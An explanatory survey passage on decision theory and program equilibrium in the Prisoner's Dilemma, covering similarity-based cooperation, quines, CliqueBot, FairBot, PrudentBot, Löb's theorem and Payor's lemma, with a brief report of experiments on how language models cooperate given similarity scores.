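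He adds that one could turn a brute physical cause into a sophisticated predictor in tiny steps, and at some step the theory's advice would flip. Demski answers that every theory that picks the best option has such flips, since a tiny change in value can reverse which of two options is better. This is a fair answer if the agent is unsure whether a process depends on its algorithm, because expected values can then change smoothly even though the choice jumps. But Demski's answer doesn't explain what the agent is unsure about.

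In his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks how far an imagined change in one agent's decision should spread to other agents. In his example, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, his father would probably not have had him, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory tells him to have the child. A reader objected that if father and son must decide alike, the example requires an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect matches between agents in mind.

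Schwarz also asks what happens to the function's other outputs. Suppose it returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent imagines the function returning A in the first problem, does it still return B′ in the second? If not, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. He wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is not a mathematical impossibility. That would avoid the question of sameness for the agent itself, but the agent would still need a reason to think a distant twin is the same kind of agent.

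### The part of a person that decides

No two people run the same program in full, so if logical correlation applies to people, it must apply to some smaller part of them. Soares separates a whole person from the decision algorithm they use on a simple problem. His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better hunting a hare. Two people may recognise the game, do the same short calculation and both choose the stag. If you asked each of them to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would probably draw different things, because the drawings depend on much more of what makes each person different.

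On this view, the calculation the hunters share governs both of them, and neither controls the other. The same goes for a predictor, who might easily work out whether you will take one box but could never guess what you will draw. Howard's programs have the same structure, since they share one subroutine and differ everywhere else.

The size of the shared part varies from person to person. Soares grants that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem brings much more of their personality to the decision than someone who settled on a rule long ago. Two waverers may therefore share very little, even if they have read the same arguments and make the same choice.

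### Partial similarity

We can put numbers on an imperfect match. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. With the twin dilemma's payoffs:

- cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defecting is worth 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better only when p is above 3/4, the threshold that follows from Lewis's formula. Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, give a general version:

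p* = (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Here p* = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. Fischer and Savranevski let pairs of strangers meet briefly before playing one-shot games of this kind. They report that the payoffs and the players' impressions of how similar they were to each other together accounted for the players' choices.

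A high rate of matching does not by itself make cooperating the better choice. Suppose two players each defect 95 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. Their moves match 90.5 percent of the time, but one player's choice to cooperate is no evidence of what the other will do. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and r the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting 1 + 2r, so cooperating is better only if q − r is more than 1/2. For the unrelated defectors, q and r are both 0.05, so the difference is zero.

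The threshold of 3/4 assumes that a player who fails to match does the opposite. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) use a model in which a player who doesn't join a switch to cooperation keeps defecting, so r is 0 and cooperating is better once q is above 1/2. An agent that learns only that its opponent is "60 percent similar" should therefore defect under the first assumption and cooperate under the second.

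All these calculations use the agent's own move as evidence about the other player's. A causal decision theorist rejects that step and defects no matter how similar the players are.

A functional decision theorist needs to know why two agents match. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence between an agent and its predictor without removing it. That covers a faulty copy, but not a player whose algorithm is merely similar. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) illustrates the problem with three examples: a brother, a near-exact copy, and two successive versions of the AI model Claude. It suggests that there is probably no answer to whether changing one algorithm would change the other.

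### Cooperating on a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) avoid this question by asking what the agents' designers should do. Each designer submits a policy. The agents then see a number measuring how different the two policies are, and choose their moves. A designer who changes their policy also changes the number the other agent sees, so even a causal decision theorist can take that effect into account.

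In their simplest example, each policy is a threshold. An agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one designer then lowers a threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so that designer's agent defects 20 percent of the time and the other agent defects 10 percent of the time. With the twin dilemma's payoffs, the designer gains 0.2 × 1 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.1 × 2 from the other agent's, for a net change of zero. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though only just. If each act of cooperation were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, the designer would lose 0.1 by making the change. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium.

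Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. One player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, for average payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3. Their proof supports this outcome with a measure under which two different policies count as similar and a policy counts as different from its own copy. They rule out such results in a class of symmetric games that includes the twin dilemma by placing conditions on the measure. One condition is that nothing may count as more similar to a policy than its own copy. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs. The choice of measure therefore determines much of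 what a definition of "same algorithm" would have determined.

They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. The networks played a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. When the networks started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended in defection or close to it, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preliminary training but soon unlearned some of that cooperation. Twenty-six of these runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

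Kundu and colleagues gave similarity scores to nine language models, most of them small or inexpensive, and told each to maximise its own points in a game with the twin dilemma's payoffs. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning like a causal decision theorist. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at 100 percent.

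The researchers also varied what the score supposedly measured. Some models cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses, which don't help predict how another player will choose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the coin tosses matched perfectly.

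## Infinite regress and finite self-reference

The obvious way to find out what a deterministic program will do is to run it. Suppose program A plays the twin dilemma by running its opponent's code, with A's own code as input, and then choosing a reply. Against a program that always defects, this works, because A runs it, gets D and answers. But suppose the opponent, B, uses the same method:

```
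A needs B's move, so it runs B
    B needs A's move, so it runs A
        A needs B's move, so it runs B
            B needs A's move, so it runs A
                ...
```

Each simulation waits for the result of the next, and the sequence never ends, so neither program returns a move. A would hang at the same point whether it was designed to copy its opponent, do the opposite, or ignore the result and defect.

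Howard therefore wanted his tournament rules to make every program answer within a fixed time. Programs can also set their own limits. One that he described simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if the simulation finishes, and defects if it does not. Two copies of this program always answer, but they both defect, however large N is. Each copy's run includes an N-step simulation of the other as well as some bookkeeping, so neither can finish simulating the other in N steps.

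### Four separate problems

Mutual simulation is one of four difficulties that are easy to confuse. The computation never halts, but self-reference is not the cause. A program that keeps counting up from 1 also never halts, and it contains no self-reference.

A hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs is also endless. In Rapoport's argument for cooperating, Row knows that Column is rational, Column knows that Row knows this, and so on. Such a hierarchy prevents a choice only if the decision procedure has to finish every level before choosing. If two players sit at a table and hear a referee announce the rules, each knows the rules, each knows that the other knows them, and so on at every level, though neither has worked through the levels.

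Self-reference need not cause an infinite regress, because a finite program can contain its own description without containing an endless series of nested descriptions.

Finally, an agent may reason from a false premise, such as "if this program returned D" when the program returns C. This is a single supposition rather than a chain, and unlimited computing time would not make it true.

| Problem | Is there an endless chain? | What would deal with it |
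|---|---|---|
| A computation that never halts | yes, of calls | replacing some call with a step that finishes |
| Beliefs about beliefs | yes, of beliefs | a finite fact that implies every level |
| A program that refers to itself | no | quining |
| A premise that contradicts a fact | no | an account of what follows from an impossible premise |

Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the others. A program can have its own source code and still run forever, or it can halt immediately but rely on an impossible premise.

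### How a program can use its own text

A program cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would be as long as the whole program and leave no room for the rest. It can instead store part of its text once and use it twice. Howard first did this in plain English, with instructions that check whether a text consists of a certain passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The instructions themselves have that form. He then wrote a version in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines repeated as data, and a line marking the end. This program goes through its data twice, first to check the other program's instructions and then to check the other program's data.

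In the language Python, two lines are enough for a program that recognises its own text and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma accordingly:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef move(other): return "C" if other == s %% s else "D"'
def move(other): return "C" if other == s % s else "D"
```

The input `other` is the opponent's text. The first line stores a template, `s`, with a gap marked `%r`. In the second line, the expression `s % s` fills that gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. This reproduces the two lines above, character for character. The program can therefore compare its opponent's text with its own without storing a full copy of its own text. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

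The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is always possible. According to his recursion theorem, for any program Q that takes two inputs there is a program p such that, for every input y,

p(y) = Q(p, y)

The program p returns whatever Q would return given p's text and y. In the Python example, Q returns C if its two inputs are identical and D otherwise.

To construct p, let d(t) be the text of a program that, on input y, runs program t on the pair (t, y). Producing d(t) from t is a mechanical piece of editing. Let T be the program that, on inputs t and y, runs Q on the pair (d(t), y). Now take p to be d(T). Then

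p(y) = T(T, y) = Q(d(T), y) = Q(p, y)

All of these programs are finite, and p never has to run itself to obtain its own text. *Loebian cooperation version 2* points out that the theorem also allows programs that refer to each other. Howard suggested a pair, P and Q, that would cooperate even though neither recognised itself.

The diagonal lemma does the same for formulas. Let F(x) be any formula of PA with a gap, x, for a number. The lemma provides a sentence G for which PA proves

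G ↔ F(⌜G⌝)

where ⌜G⌝ is the Gödel number of G. To build G, let sub(n) be the number of the sentence we get by taking formula number n and putting n in its gap. Let k be the number of the formula F(sub(x)), and let G be F(sub(k)). We got G by putting k in the gap of formula number k, so sub(k) is G's own number. Gödel's famous unprovable sentence comes from choosing "x is not the number of a provable sentence" as F.

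Barasz and colleagues represent each agent as a formula with one free variable, and the agent cooperates if the formula is true of its opponent's Gödel number. The lemma lets them construct a formula that is true only of its own number, the logical counterpart of the Python program. It also lets them define FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

Neither result guarantees that a self-referring program halts. If Q(x, y) is the instruction to run y with x as its input, the recursion theorem produces a program that feeds its own text to its opponent and waits, as A does in the trace above. A program can safely obtain its own source code, but it may never halt if it runs that code or runs another program that does.

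### Supposing an output instead of computing it

Timeless decision theory needs self-reference because its formula mentions "this computation" from inside the computation. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky proposes writing the formula with a "Godelian diagonal", a self-referential construction. The agent can then assume each available output in turn, instead of running the shared code to find out what it and its twin will do. With two actions, the agent does two calculations, and it finishes if both of them do.

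This removes the regress of calls, but leaves open how the agent should trace the consequences of each assumption. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the theory as incomplete where computations depend on one another, have uncertain correlations, or reason about one another abstractly rather than by exact simulation. At this point in his longer paper, Yudkowsky describes the procedure only informally. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an option should still look best assuming one has chosen it.

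A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found a case that shows why opponents who reason about the agent are difficult to handle. You submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that run timeless decision theory. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The other programs know what you submitted, but each assigns equal probability to facing your program or another timeless one. If you submit a causal program, which always defects, a timeless program's expected payoff is 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates and your program gets 6. If you submit a timeless program, all the programs cooperate and yours gets 5. The timeless theory therefore seems to recommend submitting a causal program.

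Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the theory for problems in which the other party's behaviour follows directly from the agent's. Here, the others respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs, and he had already listed such cases as an open problem. An agent cannot work out how such opponents would respond just by supposing that it produces a particular output.

The device also replaces one of the four problems with another, since all but one of the agent's suppositions contradict a fact. Yudkowsky thinks this causes nearly all the confusion about problems like Newcomb's. He does not expect observation to settle which decision theory's suppositions are right, because the theories disagree about what would have followed from acts the agent did not perform, and nobody can observe those consequences.

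### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The Python program avoids both the regress and the impossible premise because it never runs its opponent and never computes what would happen if it made a different move. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard, who arrived at the idea independently, called his version MIRROR. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. The program never receives the payoff of 0, because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate back.

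Howard calculated the scores for a small tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. A defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A copy of MIRROR earns 2 in each of its four games against other copies and 1 in each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13. Howard also argued that a small group of other programs could not successfully invade a population of only MIRROR programs.

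Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, generalised the idea. He began from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In his setting, each player submits a program that can read the other programs' text and whose output is the player's move. A program equilibrium is a choice of one program for each player such that no player can gain by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, so every program halts.

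Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium in the twin dilemma. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

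As with similarity scores, a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because a player who submits a different program changes what the other program reads. The argument therefore does not rely on acausal dependence, but the result shows that a program can make its move depend on its opponent's nature without a regress.

Comparing texts can also enforce unequal agreements. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any combination of independently randomised moves that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in the twin dilemma. For example, the first player could always cooperate while the second cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Both submit the same program, which uses the player's number to select its part and defects if the texts differ. The first player cannot gain by submitting a different program, because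 the second player's program would then defect, leaving the first with at most 1.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares notation. If we add a second space after `return` in both lines of the Python program, we get another working CliqueBot. Each version cooperates with its own copies, but the two versions defect against each other and get 1 each instead of 2. Howard saw that extra spaces would do this to his BASIC program, and remarked that such minute differences also divide groups in the real world. The logical version has the same weakness, since two CliqueBots written with different Gödel numberings also defect against each other. One could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody outside the program would then have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust.

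CliqueBot also defects against four better-designed programs, which Oesterheld (2022) compares with it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Three of them search for proofs, and the fourth simulates its opponent but stops at random. All four cooperate with their own copies, and with suitable settings, any two of them cooperate with each other.

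### Binmore's objection

The suggestion that players might read each other's Gödel numbers came from Binmore, whose *Modeling Rational Players* (1988) explored what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. Barasz and colleagues report that he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. For Binmore, rationality includes the ability to exploit bad play. In a passage they quote, he argues that a player must be able to cope with opponents who do not reason as it does. Otherwise, rational players risk resembling the bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had done the same.

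CliqueBot partly meets this standard. It defects against a program that always cooperates, scoring 3. But it only distinguishes exact copies of itself from other programs, so it treats a CliqueBot with an extra space in its source code the same as a program that always defects. Binmore's complaint about players who can only reason about their own kind is therefore a fairly strong objection to CliqueBot.

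The equilibrium does not refute his view of the original game. Defecting is dominant when the players choose moves, but always defecting is not dominant when they choose programs, because it earns 1 against CliqueBot, while CliqueBot earns 2 against itself. One can accept Tennenholtz's theorem and still hold that two players who simply choose C or D should both defect. The superrational conclusion requires showing that exact copies are already in something like the program game when they choose their moves, and comparing their texts does not show this.

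### Decisions that never settle

A regress can arise even when an agent never calls another program. In 1984 Ellery Eells, a defender of evidential decision theory, proposed that an agent make a tentative decision, update its beliefs on having made it, and decide again, repeating this until the decision stops changing. He was extending the tickle defence to agents who cannot detect their own motives by introspection. Yudkowsky notes that nothing guarantees the process will ever stop.

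In the chewing-gum problem, the agent's deliberation quickly settles on chewing. An agent that tentatively decides to chew takes this as evidence that it has the gene, while one that tentatively decides to abstain takes this as evidence that it lacks the gene. Chewing lowers the risk in both cases, so the first agent decides to chew again, and the second switches to chewing and stays there.

Suppose that a reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take. If the agent tentatively decides to take the left box, that is evidence that the money is in the right one, so the agent switches to the right box. That decision is evidence that the money is in the left one, so the agent switches back. Each step is finite and easy, but the sequence never ends. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would produce an answer, but another round would overturn it.

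The same obstacle appears without any repetition in a program that reads a prediction of its move and does the opposite, returning D if it reads "C" and C if it reads "D". This program always halts, doesn't refer to itself, and anyone can understand it completely. There is no regress to remove, yet nobody can show it a correct prediction of its move, because either prediction makes it do the opposite.

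Keeping a prediction secret from the program it is about does not help if that program can work it out. Suppose P is a program that always halts and predicts other programs' moves from their text. By the recursion theorem, there is a contrary program that obtains its own text, runs P on it, and does the opposite of what P predicts. P is therefore wrong about that program. If P instead tries to predict the contrary program by simulating it, P runs a program that runs P, and neither returns. Turing's proof about halting uses much the same construction.

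An agent can suppose its own output without being in the same position as the contrary program, as long as it treats each output as an option to compare with the others. It would be in that position if it treated one of the outputs as a forecast and had a rule for defying forecasts.

A predictor can forecast a contrary program if the program cannot reproduce the predictor's calculations. In Howard's imagined tournament, a program with a higher limit on its simulations could forecast the moves of programs with lower limits. Every program could be forecast by another, and none would be superior to all the rest. If a predictor may answer with a probability, it can also forecast 50 percent, which can be correct for a program that randomises.

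## Proving cooperation instead of simulating it

We can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. A program that counts from 1 to 10^100 and then returns C would take too long to run, but a short proof shows that it finishes and returns C. Similarly, if a program searches for an object and returns C if it finds one, we can see from the code that a successful search leads to C, even if we don't know whether the search will succeed. We can then use that conditional as a premise.

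Conditionals like this let two programs reason about each other without the regress that troubled Howard. A program has to carry out another program's search to simulate it, but can reason about it knowing only what follows if the search succeeds. *Acausal normalcy* (2023) draws the same contrast between nested simulations, which overflow a computer's memory, and the finite arguments that two programs can write out about each other.

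### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. In symbols,

FB(X) = C ↔ □(X(FB) = C)

If PA is sound, FairBot never receives the payoff of 0, because it cooperates only when its opponent provably cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

Taken literally, FairBot would search forever against an opponent that defects, since there is always another proof to check. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, therefore treat such agents as idealised machines that can ask an oracle whether a proof exists. (A FairBot that gives up at a fixed proof length also cooperates with its copies, if the limit is high enough.)

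Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if PA proves that the other cooperates. Such a proof seems to require showing that the other FairBot finds a proof, which would require showing that the first one does, and so on. The programs also cooperate in a version with a proof limit, which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, about 95 percent expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

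### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 to answer Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. Substituting a contradiction for P gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

The proof uses three facts about □:

- Necessitation: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P, because PA can check the proof.
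- Distributivity: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because one can join a proof of P → Q to a proof of P.
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □P → □□P, which is necessitation stated inside PA.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, which provides a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P. In other words, L amounts to the claim that P holds if L is provable. Now suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

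1. L → (□L → P), by the choice of L
2. □L → □(□L → P), from 1 by necessitation and distributivity
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from 2 by distributivity
4. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation
5. □L → □P, from 3 and 4
6. □L → P, from 5 and the assumption that □P → P
7. L, from 6 by the choice of L
8. □L, from 7 by necessitation
9. P, from 6 and 8

The argument is finite, and only L refers to itself. Critch and colleagues found this unsatisfying because L is hard to relate to anything the agents do. They wanted a proof that refers to itself directly: "This is a proof of P, so P is provable. If P is provable, then P. Therefore P." In 2022 they conjectured that this argument could be made rigorous.

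### Two FairBots written differently

Let FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 be separate programs. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA proves:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' code
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from 1
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 2 and 3
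5. A ∧ B, from 4 by Löb's theorem

Since PA proves both A and B, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished 2012 draft.

The derivation uses no facts about the programs except the conditionals in line 1. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different Gödel numberings, either of which would make two CliqueBots defect. They can even search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems prove everything that PA proves, so a proof in PA that both programs cooperate is enough for each FairBot. However, the false axiom makes a FairBot exploitable, because it will cooperate with a program that returns C only if PA proves 0 = 1, and get 0 when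 that program defects.

Two ordinary FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them still faces a FairBot, which cooperates only if the replacement does, so the player can get at most 2.

### Why the programs don't settle on defection

Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection by showing that PA proves the FairBots cooperate. Soundness alone would not rule it out, because if PA had no such proof, both FairBots would defect, and a sound system has no proof of a false statement. Cooperation and defection differ because the programs cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation and defect only when none exists. Defection can't be self-fulfilling in a similar way, because PA, if consistent, never proves that a statement has no proof in PA.

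Critch and colleagues reversed FairBot's rule with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When two copies meet, the same derivation applies with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so both find the proof and defect. This happens even though the program seems more generous than FairBot, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

They also conjectured that a FairBot with a proof limit defects against this mirror image of itself, while the mirror image cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) for a formal system in which swapping C and D throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length. In that system, a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. FairBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that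 defects.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that returns C whatever its input, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They answer the objection that exploiting such an opponent is unkind with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of starting an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

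Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1, being sound, does not prove that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, which partly meets Binmore's demand that a rational player exploit bad play.

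PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its DefectBot test because the same test in plain PA would exclude FairBot as well as CooperateBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, which PA+1 can do but PA cannot. With both tests in PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and even against its own copies.

The table gives the outcomes among five programs, with the row program's move first. The last column is the row program's total payoff in the twin dilemma from one game against each of the five, including a copy of itself.

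| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D | 4 |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | 7 |
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D | 8 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 8 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 9 |

### Agents as formulas

Barasz and colleagues describe agents in provability logic, which studies the general laws that □ obeys, to avoid inventing a new proof for every pairing. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent moves against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, so every mention of an opponent's move in its formula falls inside a □. The listed agents must be simpler so that the definitions aren't circular.

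An agent with an empty list, such as FairBot, has rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its list contains DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it distinguishes between opponents that PA proves to behave identically.

Barasz and colleagues proved that if PA proves that a rank 0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. When PA proves that an agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates back, so a rank 0 agent, which looks only at its own game, cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot. To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent has to check how its opponent plays against a third agent. PrudentBot uses DefectBot for this check, however arbitrary that choice may seem.

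### Computing an outcome

We can compute how two modal agents play by using a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a method from Saul Kripke's semantics for modal logic. The statement □P is true in a world if P is true in every lower-numbered world. No world is below world 0, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥. World 0 thus represents the supposition that PA is inconsistent. World 1 represents the supposition that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. In fact all these systems are consistent, so the real outcome is the one that persists as we go up the chain.

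Every move in the agents' formulas is inside a □, so the value of a move in one world depends only on the worlds below. We can fill in world 0, then world 1, and so on, and only one value is possible at each step, so each pairing has exactly one outcome. The values stop changing after finitely many worlds, and two members of the team wrote a program that computes them.

Take FairBot against PrudentBot. Let f be the statement that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, p that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, and q that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. Then

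- q ↔ □⊥, because DefectBot never cooperates
- f ↔ □p
- p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q)

The last part of p is PrudentBot's DefectBot test. PA+1 proves ¬q exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency, written ¬□⊥, implies ¬q.

In world 0, everything that begins with □ is true, so q, f and p are all true.

In world 1, we look down at world 0. A contradiction is not true there, so □⊥ is false, and so is q. Since p was true in world 0, f is true. For p to be true, f and the conditional ¬□⊥ → ¬q must both have been true in world 0. Both were, the conditional because its premise was false, so p is true.

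For world 2, we also check world 1, where f and p are true and q is false. The conditional holds there too, so f and p are true in world 2. The same reasoning applies in every higher world, so the two programs cooperate.

The table compares these values with those for a weakened PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot test in PA, so that p ↔ □f ∧ □¬q.

| World | q | f | p | f, weakened | p, weakened |
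|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | false |
| 3 and above | false | true | true | false | false |

The weakened test fails in every world above 0 because q is true in world 0. FairBot therefore stops cooperating one world later, and the programs end up defecting.

An earlier method, proposed in 2011 by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, lacked this uniqueness. It looks for moves that satisfy both players' rules when each rule refers directly to the other player's move. Barasz and colleagues point out that many pairs of rules have several solutions, and that some have none, such as when one player matches the other's move and the other does the opposite.

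The provability version of that pairing has one outcome, mutual defection. FairBot plays a contrary program, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects. On the chain, FairBot cooperates only in worlds 0 and 1 and the contrary program only in world 0, so both actually defect. FairBot's defection is true, but PA does not prove it, so the contrary program defects.

People have since checked much of this work by computer. Berns formalised the modal agents in the proof checker Lean in 2026, according to Duclaux and colleagues, who did the same for programs with proof limits.

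### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Andrew Critch published a shorter route to cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads □x → x as a statement of trustworthiness: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. According to the lemma, a group cooperates if verifying its own trustworthiness is enough to make it cooperate. PA proves each of these lines:

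1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by necessitation and distributivity
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), from 4 by necessitation
6. x, from 3 and 5

The proof needs neither the specially constructed sentence L nor internal necessitation. By Critch's count, it takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, because its proof uses only necessitation and distributivity.

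This approach also extends easily to groups. Suppose three agents each use their own extension of PA, and let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each agent cooperates if its system proves that E holds whenever all three systems prove E. It follows that all three cooperate.

Payor arrived at the lemma by imagining an agent that examines its opponent's reasoning but assumes that the opponent always gets the answer yes when it checks whether the agent cooperates. If a means that the agent cooperates and b that its opponent does, the agent's rule is a ↔ □(□a → b). *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) traces this rule on a graph of worlds. Supposing that one such agent defects against another leads to a contradiction two worlds down, compared with four in a similar treatment of FairBot's usual rule. The post compares this to one player imagining the other imagining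 them, and stopping there.

*Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) observes that the new rule, Payor's condition, is equivalent to FairBot's. If a holds, then PA proves □a → b. PA also proves □a, because a is a statement that something is provable. So PA proves b. Conversely, if PA proves b, it proves □a → b, and therefore a holds. For two players, Payor's lemma simplifies the proof of cooperation but does not change the agent's behaviour.

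Other unexploitable agents also cooperate with themselves. One example, from a reader of the same post, is a ↔ □□b, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. Running that test in a stronger system would fix this particular case, and Barasz and colleagues recommend doing so because it lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents at no risk.

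Attempts to rebuild PrudentBot in Payor's style have also struggled to avoid consistency assumptions. One proposal replaced the DefectBot test with a check on how the opponent would respond to a proof that PrudentBot defects. Its proposer then found that even assuming PA's consistency was not enough to prove that the new program cooperates with FairBot.

### No best program

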